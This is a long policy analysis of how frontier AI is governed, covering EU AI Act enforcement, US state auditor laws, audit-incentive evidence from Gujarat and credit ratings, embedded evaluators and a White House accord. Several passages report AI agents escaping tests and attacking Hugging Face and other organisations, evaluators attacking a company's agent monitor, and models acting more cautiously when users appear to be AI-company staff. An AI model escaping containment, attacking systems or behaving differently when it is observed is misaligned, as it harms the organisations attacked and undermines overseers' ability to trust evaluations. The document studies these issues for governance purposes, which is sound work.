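*Deep dive into the AI Act* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a "significant impact" on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale", for instance through products that other companies build on the model.

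This definition does not settle how likely or how severe the harm has to be. A model that could help an amateur plan a chemical attack clearly belongs in the category, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot would belong if it made millions of students worse at writing.

The standard for "high-impact" capabilities also changes as AI advances, because it covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. To make classification easier, the law presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. But the threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, not how much risk they may take.

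According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, those duties include notifying the Commission of the model, assessing and reducing its risks, and reporting incidents. Developers must also test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and protect it against theft.

### Each developer sets its own limit

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote it after taking comments from about 1,000 participants, including the developers. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code doesn't give those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

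Signatories must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The code doesn't set an acceptable level for any of them. Each developer defines its own measurable tiers of risk, justifies which risks it treats as acceptable and leaves a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. It sends its safety policy and a report on each model to the AI Office, but it doesn't need the office's approval to release a model.

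Suppose novices succeed in 10% of simulated break-ins to a computer network without a model's help and 14% with it. One developer accepts any model that adds less than five percentage points, so it can release this one. Another refuses to release a model that raises the success rate by more than a quarter. This model raises it by 40%, so the second developer would have to hold it back.

The AI Office could tell the first developer that its criterion is too lax. But neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit that would support that view, so the office would have to decide for itself how much help to attackers is too much. Other developers would probably treat that decision as the new limit. This would be policy-making in the first sense, even if the office presented it as a technical assessment.

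So far the Commission has given more guidance on who should make such decisions inside a company. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. This requirement addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in many companies' safety policies, but a company can meet it and still choose a dangerous limit.

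### From alert to fine

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal warning called a qualified alert. For example, it could send one if it found that a model can break into hospital networks by itself, even if the developer considered the risk acceptable. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can also open a case without one.

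The AI Office would normally begin by requesting documents, such as the developer's test results. If these are insufficient, or the alert points to a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

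The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act, ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A larger company might willingly pay 3%, about 11 days' revenue, to keep a profitable model on sale, so an order to withdraw the model is the more serious threat.

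The developer can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel a fine or change its size. An order stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

| Step | Who acts | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Scientific panel | The Commission |
| Request and evaluation | AI Office, sometimes with outside experts | The Commission |
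| Order or fine | The Commission | Governments propose one commissioner per country; the European Parliament approves them as a group |
| Review | General Court, then Court of Justice | National governments jointly, for renewable six-year terms |

The Commission, or people it has appointed, takes every step until a case reaches court. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, and Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The US Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power.

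### The constitutional objection

EU law reserves certain choices for the legislature (the European Parliament and the national governments' ministers). Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, argues that rules on systemic risk may leave some of those choices to companies and the Commission. Terms such as "public security" have no settled legal meaning here, so someone must decide what they protect and when they justify restricting people's rights. Palumbo relies mainly on two judgments about delegation and on later cases about the powers of the EU executive.

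In the first case, *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steelmaker challenged its bill for a levy that subsidised imported scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run the fund. The Court of Justice ruled for Meroni. It held that an authority may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if it can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion to make economic policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace the authority's own.

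The second case concerned short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply. Legislators had given an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the power to ban the practice in an emergency. Britain argued that this broke the *Meroni* limits, but the Court upheld the power in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The agency could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not dealt with adequately, it had to consult other bodies first, and any ban expired after three months unless the agency renewed it. Deciding what counts as a "threat" takes judgement, but the Court accepted that discretion because these conditions limited it.

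Neither case applies well to the Commission, because they concerned private bodies and an agency, whereas the EU treaties directly give the Commission the task of applying EU law. For more than 60 years it has decided when a powerful company's behaviour counts as "abuse" of a dominant position, another open-ended term. Deciding that a particular model poses an unacceptable risk is the same kind of act, so *Meroni* probably wouldn't prevent it.

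When the Commission supplements or amends a law, it may not decide the law's "essential elements". In 2012 the Court annulled rules for sea patrols that let border guards stop ships and detain people, because only the legislature could authorise such serious interference with people's rights. The Act expressly allows the Commission to adjust the computing threshold. But if the Commission issued a general rule that fixed an acceptable yearly risk of mass death, a developer could plausibly argue that the Commission had taken over the legislature's job. Its decisions may therefore be less open to legal challenge if it judges one model at a time, even though developers would know in advance what to expect under a general rule.

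The objection about companies is also weaker than *Meroni* suggests. The scrap fund had power over other businesses, whereas a developer that sets a safety limit is mostly deciding how to run its own. Drivers likewise work out for themselves what speed is "reasonable". The objection is stronger when a safety measure restricts other people, for instance if a developer stops its model from discussing security flaws that journalists or researchers want to understand.

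### Legislators' goals and judges' limits

Palumbo is right that somebody outside the legislature will make political choices, whether or not that is lawful. Defenders of the Act can answer that legislators already chose the goals when they named the interests to protect and required developers to reduce risks to them. They can also argue that a fixed list of dangers would soon be out of date. The Act's history supports this second argument. The Commission's original proposal came almost two years before ChatGPT, as Carey notes, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

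This is a good reason to leave the list of dangers open, but a weaker reason not to define the acceptable level of danger. New methods of attack can appear within a few months, while people's views on what chance of mass death is tolerable change much more slowly. Legislators could have set an acceptable level of risk for the gravest harms and let the Commission decide how to measure the risk.

Courts review the Commission's reasons, checking whether it heard the developer, got the facts right and drew conclusions that the evidence can support. But on complex scientific questions, they overturn its assessment only if it made a "manifest error".

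A dispute over animal feed shows how much discretion this leaves. In 1998 the EU banned the antibiotic virginiamycin as a feed additive because it feared that resistant bacteria would infect people, although its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The manufacturer sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the judges upheld the ban, holding that public authorities, not their scientific advisers, must decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society.

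If judges take the same approach to AI, the Commission could withdraw a model that its panel considered safe, as long as it gave good scientific reasons for disagreeing. It could probably also leave the model on sale. Courts would make the Commission argue carefully, but they would rarely determine how cautious it had to be.

A developer can sue the Commission over an order or a fine, but a hospital that fears an attack usually can't sue to make it impose either. Judges can therefore correct some of the Commission's excessive caution but very little of its excessive leniency.

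### The first requests

When the Commission's powers began, the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit's first problem was already in the news. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

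Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

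The requests were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. In some EU procedures a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But the AI Act lets the Commission fine a model developer that fails to comply with a request, so these were probably binding despite the title. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also called them binding when she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She said several Chinese companies had received requests too.

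In the same interview, she said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Using this as an enforcement standard would be risky, because a developer could avoid penalties by not disclosing its concerns.

Developers' answers to the first requests left gaps. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that she thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know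 what their agents were doing.

The Commission therefore depends on developers for evidence, much as the Oversight Board depends on Meta, though the Commission can punish developers for false answers. It is trying to reduce this dependence. A spokesman said in September that it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models.

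Virkkunen told reporters in November that opening investigations was still a possible next step, though some newspapers called all this an investigation. By the end of that month, the Commission had not announced any order or fine against a model developer.

### Models that escape during a test

The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act applied to them, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, complained that the exemption leaves Europeans exposed to "dangerous experiments", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report.

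The Commission disagrees. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission won't apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. The article notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

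The exemption favours the companies, since a developer doesn't put a model on the market by losing control of it. But the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's "development", and that requirement would mean little if it covered nothing before release. If any of the models involved was already on sale in Europe, the Commission would have a much easier case. Otherwise it would be deciding how far its own authority extends. That is a question of law, so the judges would have less reason to defer and could reject the Commission's reading without assessing any of the models.

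### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration opposes regulation of the AI industry, and most of the leading developers are American. Boursorama reports that the US government tightly restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency could test the model only after months of negotiations. An unnamed European official expected this to happen again. The Commission's threat to take a model off the European market is weaker when the US government may keep it out of Europe anyway.

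Other groups want the Commission to move faster. Three research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged it, in an open letter to EU leaders, to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the signatories' complaint that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

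The slow start could be a sign of strategic caution towards Washington. But a new office with a small staff would also begin by asking questions, and the Act's procedure encourages this. The Commission has been willing to punish an American company under another law, fining Google a total of €890 million in July for breaking the EU's rules on digital markets, according to etailment. A difference in how the Commission treats American, Chinese and European developers after similar failures would be stronger evidence of strategic behaviour, but it has not yet decided enough cases to compare.

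## State-approved AI auditors in California and Illinois

The European Commission examines AI models with its own small staff, while lawmakers in several American states prefer private auditors. Under a law California passed in September 2026, the state will approve auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Illinois had already required the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, but no Illinois agency decides who is qualified. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under either law, so the best evidence on how such auditors might behave comes from other industries in which companies pay their own inspectors, and from the few outsiders AI companies have let into their offices.

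### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the bill as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints, then has until the start of 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify.

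The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and find suitable ways to measure them. The agency must also consider whether the applicant's staff have "sufficient technical expertise", and whether the applicant manages conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. An IVO may charge the company it audits "reasonable market rates", but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

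The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. The last ground is vague, and a developer unhappy with a harsh audit could base a complaint on it. The law doesn't provide for an appeal. An auditor that lost its status could probably still ask a state court to review the decision, but judges tend to defer to agencies on questions of technical competence.

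SB 813 sets no required level of safety for models. The agency judges the auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which in turn judge the models. An IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature covers only its methods, funding and governance, so it doesn't have to pass or fail a model or publish its findings. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do can choose which one.

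The developer's choice of auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the agency approves five IVOs, and all of them estimate that a model carries a 1.5% yearly risk of catastrophe. Three would accept at most 1%, and two would accept 2%. A developer who knows this will hire one of the lenient two and get a favourable report every time. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this, because the lenient auditors would give a favourable report without any such incentive. If the state picked the auditor at random, the developer's chance of a favourable report would fall to 40%. But the outcome would then depend on which auditor was assigned, just as outcomes in immigration courts depend on which judge is assigned. To remove both problems, somebody would have to set one risk ceiling for all five auditors.

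If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury a good audit, and the injured person can argue that the auditor was careless or too lenient. A companion law, AB 1405, requires all AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

### What lawmakers took out

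The original bill would have given private bodies much more power. According to its official summary, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, provided each had a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". These organisations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise.

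Courts would therefore have presumed that any risk the private certifiers found "acceptable" was reasonable. By January 2026 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had dropped that presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. The private bodies, now called IVOs, would still have certified models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists among the opponents of this version both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue businesses.

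In June the commission gained seven members and the job of writing safety standards itself. A minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and an "advanced" one would have recognised systems that went well beyond it. The governor would have appointed five of the members. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the campaign group Encode objected that this gave one branch of government too much influence, and McNerney agreed to let the leaders of each legislative chamber fill one seat. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and cybersecurity to write standards for all of them. It also pointed out that the bill left unclear whether the public could comment on the standards or challenge them in court, as it can with ordinary state regulations.

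Lawmakers met these objections by removing the commission and both levels of standards from the bill. The agency must still gather working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies to help identify standards. But no public body now has to decide what level of risk is "appropriate", as the commission would have. An IVO will still decide this privately when it tells a client that its model is safe enough. The state senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 37 to 0. Legislators may have found the bill easier to support once it no longer required anyone to decide openly how much risk was acceptable.

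Without legal protection, developers also have less reason to volunteer for an audit. Compulsory audits have proved hard to pass in California. The Assembly committee lists four bills that required audits in earlier drafts, including SB 53, the state's law on published safety policies. Trade associations had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked agreed standards. That was a fair description, but few people will train as AI auditors if nobody is required to hire them. SB 813 tries to create a supply of auditors before there is demand for them.

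### Compulsory audits in Illinois, and other versions

Illinois began by creating demand for AI auditors. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, applies to developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, but no agency approves them in advance, so each developer initially decides whether its auditor qualifies. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist yet for AI.

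The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with SB 315, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety policy. According to the Assembly committee's account of the bill, the auditor's report must identify any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary.

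Suppose a developer's policy allows a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, and its model poses a 1.5% risk. An Illinois auditor should report that the developer has complied, even if she considers 2% reckless. She can decide which departures from the policy are "material", but the developer has decided how much risk to accept. She therefore has less room to favour a client than a Californian auditor does, and less power to correct a lax policy.

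Connecticut passed a pilot scheme in May 2026 that lets its Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Taking part is voluntary, but Kalkar and colleagues report that companies whose systems pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which sounds like a weaker form of the protection California abandoned.

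Two proposals in Congress would have the federal government license IVOs. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license IVOs and require developers to hire one twice a year. The IVOs would judge both the "adequacy" of a developer's safety policy and whether the developer followed it, and CAISI could refer cases to the US Attorney General. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct, and override some state laws on AI. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. As of October 2026, neither had passed.

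| Law or proposal | Who approves auditors | Must developers hire one? | Who mainly decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | The auditor |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody | Every year from 2028 | The developer |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | No | The state |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Twice a year | The developer, subject to the auditor's view of what is adequate |
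| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Commerce Department | Twice a year | The auditor, with guidance from CAISI |

Under either federal proposal, the officials who license auditors would answer to the president. An administration that disliked strict auditors could license more lenient ones, and developers could then choose to hire those.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could cause serious pollution must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. With the regulator's help, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of hiring auditors in a two-year experiment on 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

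The researchers chose about half the plants at random and left the others under the old system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. At the chosen plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then returned to a random sample of these plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

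Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants, which had most reason to fear a penalty, made the largest cuts.

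Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The old system's false reports therefore came largely from its incentives, not just from a few dishonest people. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so their results can't show how much each change contributed.

The findings give good reason to doubt that California's ban on result-based fees will be enough. An auditor in Gujarat had a reason to report false readings even without a bonus, because he could lose the client by reporting honest ones. Assigning AI auditors at random and paying them from a common pool could remove that pressure for them too.

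Repeat checks are harder to use in AI audits than in pollution audits, where a second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. If two auditors disagree about whether a model's risk is acceptable, a third opinion doesn't establish who is right. Checks would work better on narrower claims. If a company claims that it can detect its own AI agents misbehaving, an auditor can stage 50 harmful actions and count how many the company notices, and a second team can repeat the test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases among evaluators' ordinary work, so that evaluators don't know when they are being checked.

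Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise a plant after an unfavourable audit. California's agency can remove an auditor, but SB 813 gives it no power over a developer whose model the auditor considers dangerous. Better audits might therefore make reports more truthful without making any model safer.

### Credit ratings before 2008

American financial regulators had already tried using approved private judges. They recognised a few credit rating agencies and used their ratings in rules, such as those setting how much capital a bank had to hold against an investment. The banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Kalkar and colleagues write that if one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities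 that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, so even an honest analyst using them would have been wrong. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to new securities, much as the economists assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only ordered a study, and regulators never created the board.

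Banks wanted high ratings partly because the rules rewarded high ratings even if they were inaccurate. California's abandoned presumption would have had a similar effect, because a careless auditor's certificate would have protected a developer in court as much as a careful auditor's. Under the enacted law, a poor audit offers less protection because the other side can challenge it. This is a strong argument for dropping the presumption, even though developers have less reason to seek an audit without it.

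AI auditors may be in a worse position than the rating agencies were, for two reasons. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so an auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Mistakes may also take longer to appear. Homeowners defaulted in large numbers within a few years, which exposed the agencies' bad ratings, but an auditor who underestimates a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe will probably see nothing go wrong for decades.

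In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers could pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This would work best for ordinary losses. If a policy covers at most $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer pays 1% of the damage and has much less reason to care about the rest. Brundage and colleagues concede that evidence on alternatives to payment by the audited company "remains limited", and recommend more research before anyone settles on one.

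### Who would control the arbitrator?

In a paper from November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues propose a system closer to the one in Gujarat. One body would approve IVOs and review the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, choose an IVO for each assessment and pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages, regardless of what it found. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement. Unlike the trust that pays Meta's Oversight Board, the fund wouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill. Some of this has support in the industry, since Anthropic proposed pooled funding for evaluators in June 2026.

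The paper also proposes barring IVOs from deciding which risks deserve government action. Lawmakers would list the risks and uses that require an audit, standards bodies would define the methods, and regulators and courts would decide what to do about the results. An Ohio bill would instead let each licensed IVO choose which risks to assess.

This division takes the most obvious value judgements away from auditors, but they can still make some when they choose how to test. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated computer network in 5% of its attempts. An auditor who gives it one attempt would report a 5% success rate, while one who gives it ten would report about 40%, if the attempts are independent. A regulator with a 10% ceiling would approve the model after the first audit and reject it after the second. Kalkar and colleagues would require auditors to submit a plan before they start, and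 would have a standards body approve the methods. That would make the tests consistent, but the standards body would then choose how many attempts an attacker gets, much as Europe's standards committee defines "state of the art".

Companies will also try to influence which risks lawmakers put on the list. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress in October, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The potential harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those numbers set how large the harm must be but not how likely, so somebody would still have to interpret "imminent".

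The proposed bodies would not be fully separate. The fund administrator would have its own governance but would sit inside the body that approves IVOs. The administrator would also select the panel that reviews a disputed finding. If that panel found the original auditor incompetent, it would be criticising the administrator's choice of auditor.

If a company refused to give an auditor information, an arbitrator would make a final ruling on whether access was "necessary and proportionate", which is another vague standard. If the arbitrator ruled in three cases that auditors did not need a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), later auditors would probably stop asking for them, and the arbitrator would have set a policy for the whole industry.

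Kalkar and colleagues call for an impartial arbitrator but do not say who would appoint or remove one. This is the largest gap in the plan, because control over appointments matters most when nobody can reverse a decision. If the company and the IVO each chose an arbitrator, arbitrators known for favouring one side could get more work, as they do in investment disputes. A company with dozens of disputes would also learn which arbitrators to pick, while a small IVO might have only one case. If the body that approves IVOs made the appointment, companies would suspect it of backing its own auditors. If a president made the appointment, the president could probably also dismiss the arbitrator over an unwelcome ruling.

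Several institutions could share the power to appoint arbitrators, and each arbitrator could serve one long term, like members of the proposed investment court. Legislators could keep the power to rewrite the rules on access for future cases, but not for disputes already under way. That would let them correct a bad line of rulings without repeating the NAFTA governments' interference in pending cases.

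American courts would probably insist on some review as well. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a law that sent pesticide makers to binding arbitration over payment for their safety data. But that law let judges set aside an award for fraud or other misconduct. A law that barred all court review of an arbitrator's decisions would be harder to defend.

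### Evaluators inside AI companies

For now, AI companies choose who evaluates them. In the newest arrangement, the embedded assessment, evaluators work in the developer's offices with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Charnock and colleagues trace the first to March 2026, when one person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic. The evaluator attacked part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

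METR's next inquiry came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Evaluators from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. They also had too much material for people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

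That analysis used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR ran it on a model from the same family as the attackers. The model could have shared their blind spots, although nothing published so far suggests that this distorted the findings. The credits weren't a fee for a particular result, so they wouldn't break SB 813's rule on payment. But an IVO must also avoid any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. California's agency will have to decide whether an auditor that needs the company's free credits to finish its assessment meets that test.

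After Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October.

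Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve whole reports, but removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the cuts were major. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of the Reuters story, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers said the report's main findings survived.

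The companies have good reason to want secrecy, since an evaluator who knows how a model works could take that knowledge to a rival. But the details that show how dangerous a model is may also be trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive material, and would require the evaluator to say whether the removals affect its conclusions. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and take serious concerns to the company's board or, if that failed, to the government. These terms are sensible, but until a law imposes them, a company that dislikes them can choose another evaluator.

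Even unpaid evaluators depend on a company for future access. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may tempt them to soften their criticism, which would be strategic behaviour in the third sense of "political". Nobody has yet shown that this happens. Researchers could test it by giving the same evidence to evaluators who hope to return and to others who don't, then comparing what they write.

Auditors may become less independent if they befriend the employees they work alongside. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, moves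 them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the owner. But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would make their work worse.

The models may also respond differently to insiders. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave AI models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An embedded evaluator might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

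### A few hundred specialists

Kalkar and colleagues worry that many evaluators move in the same social and professional circles as developers' staff and share their views about which dangers matter most. The paper cites researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warn of an ideological "monoculture". Such evaluators may look hard for signs that a model could help build a biological weapon, but pay less attention to whether hiring software rejects disabled applicants.

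Random assignment wouldn't solve this, because every auditor in the pool could have the same blind spot. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If shared training makes them always miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 30% however many reviewers the state adds, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

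The usual argument for approving auditors with ties to developers is that hardly anyone else can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most capable models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. If California refused to approve anyone with ties to the developers, it might exclude most of the people who understand the models. This shortage is a good reason to accept former employees of AI companies as auditors, with a waiting period before they audit an old employer. It is a weaker reason to fill a whole team with them, because a security engineer from a bank or a specialist in workplace discrimination can design useful tests alongside someone who knows how the model works.

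Training such people will take time. Illinois's first mandatory audits are due in 2028, and California must decide who counts as qualified by that year.

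## The White House accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the Federal Trade Commission

President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so his administration has relied on promises from companies, a task force that advises him, and powers that Congress created for other purposes. The most relevant of these powers are the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports and the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power to act against "unfair" business practices, a vague term that Congress narrowed after a fight over children's television.

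### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

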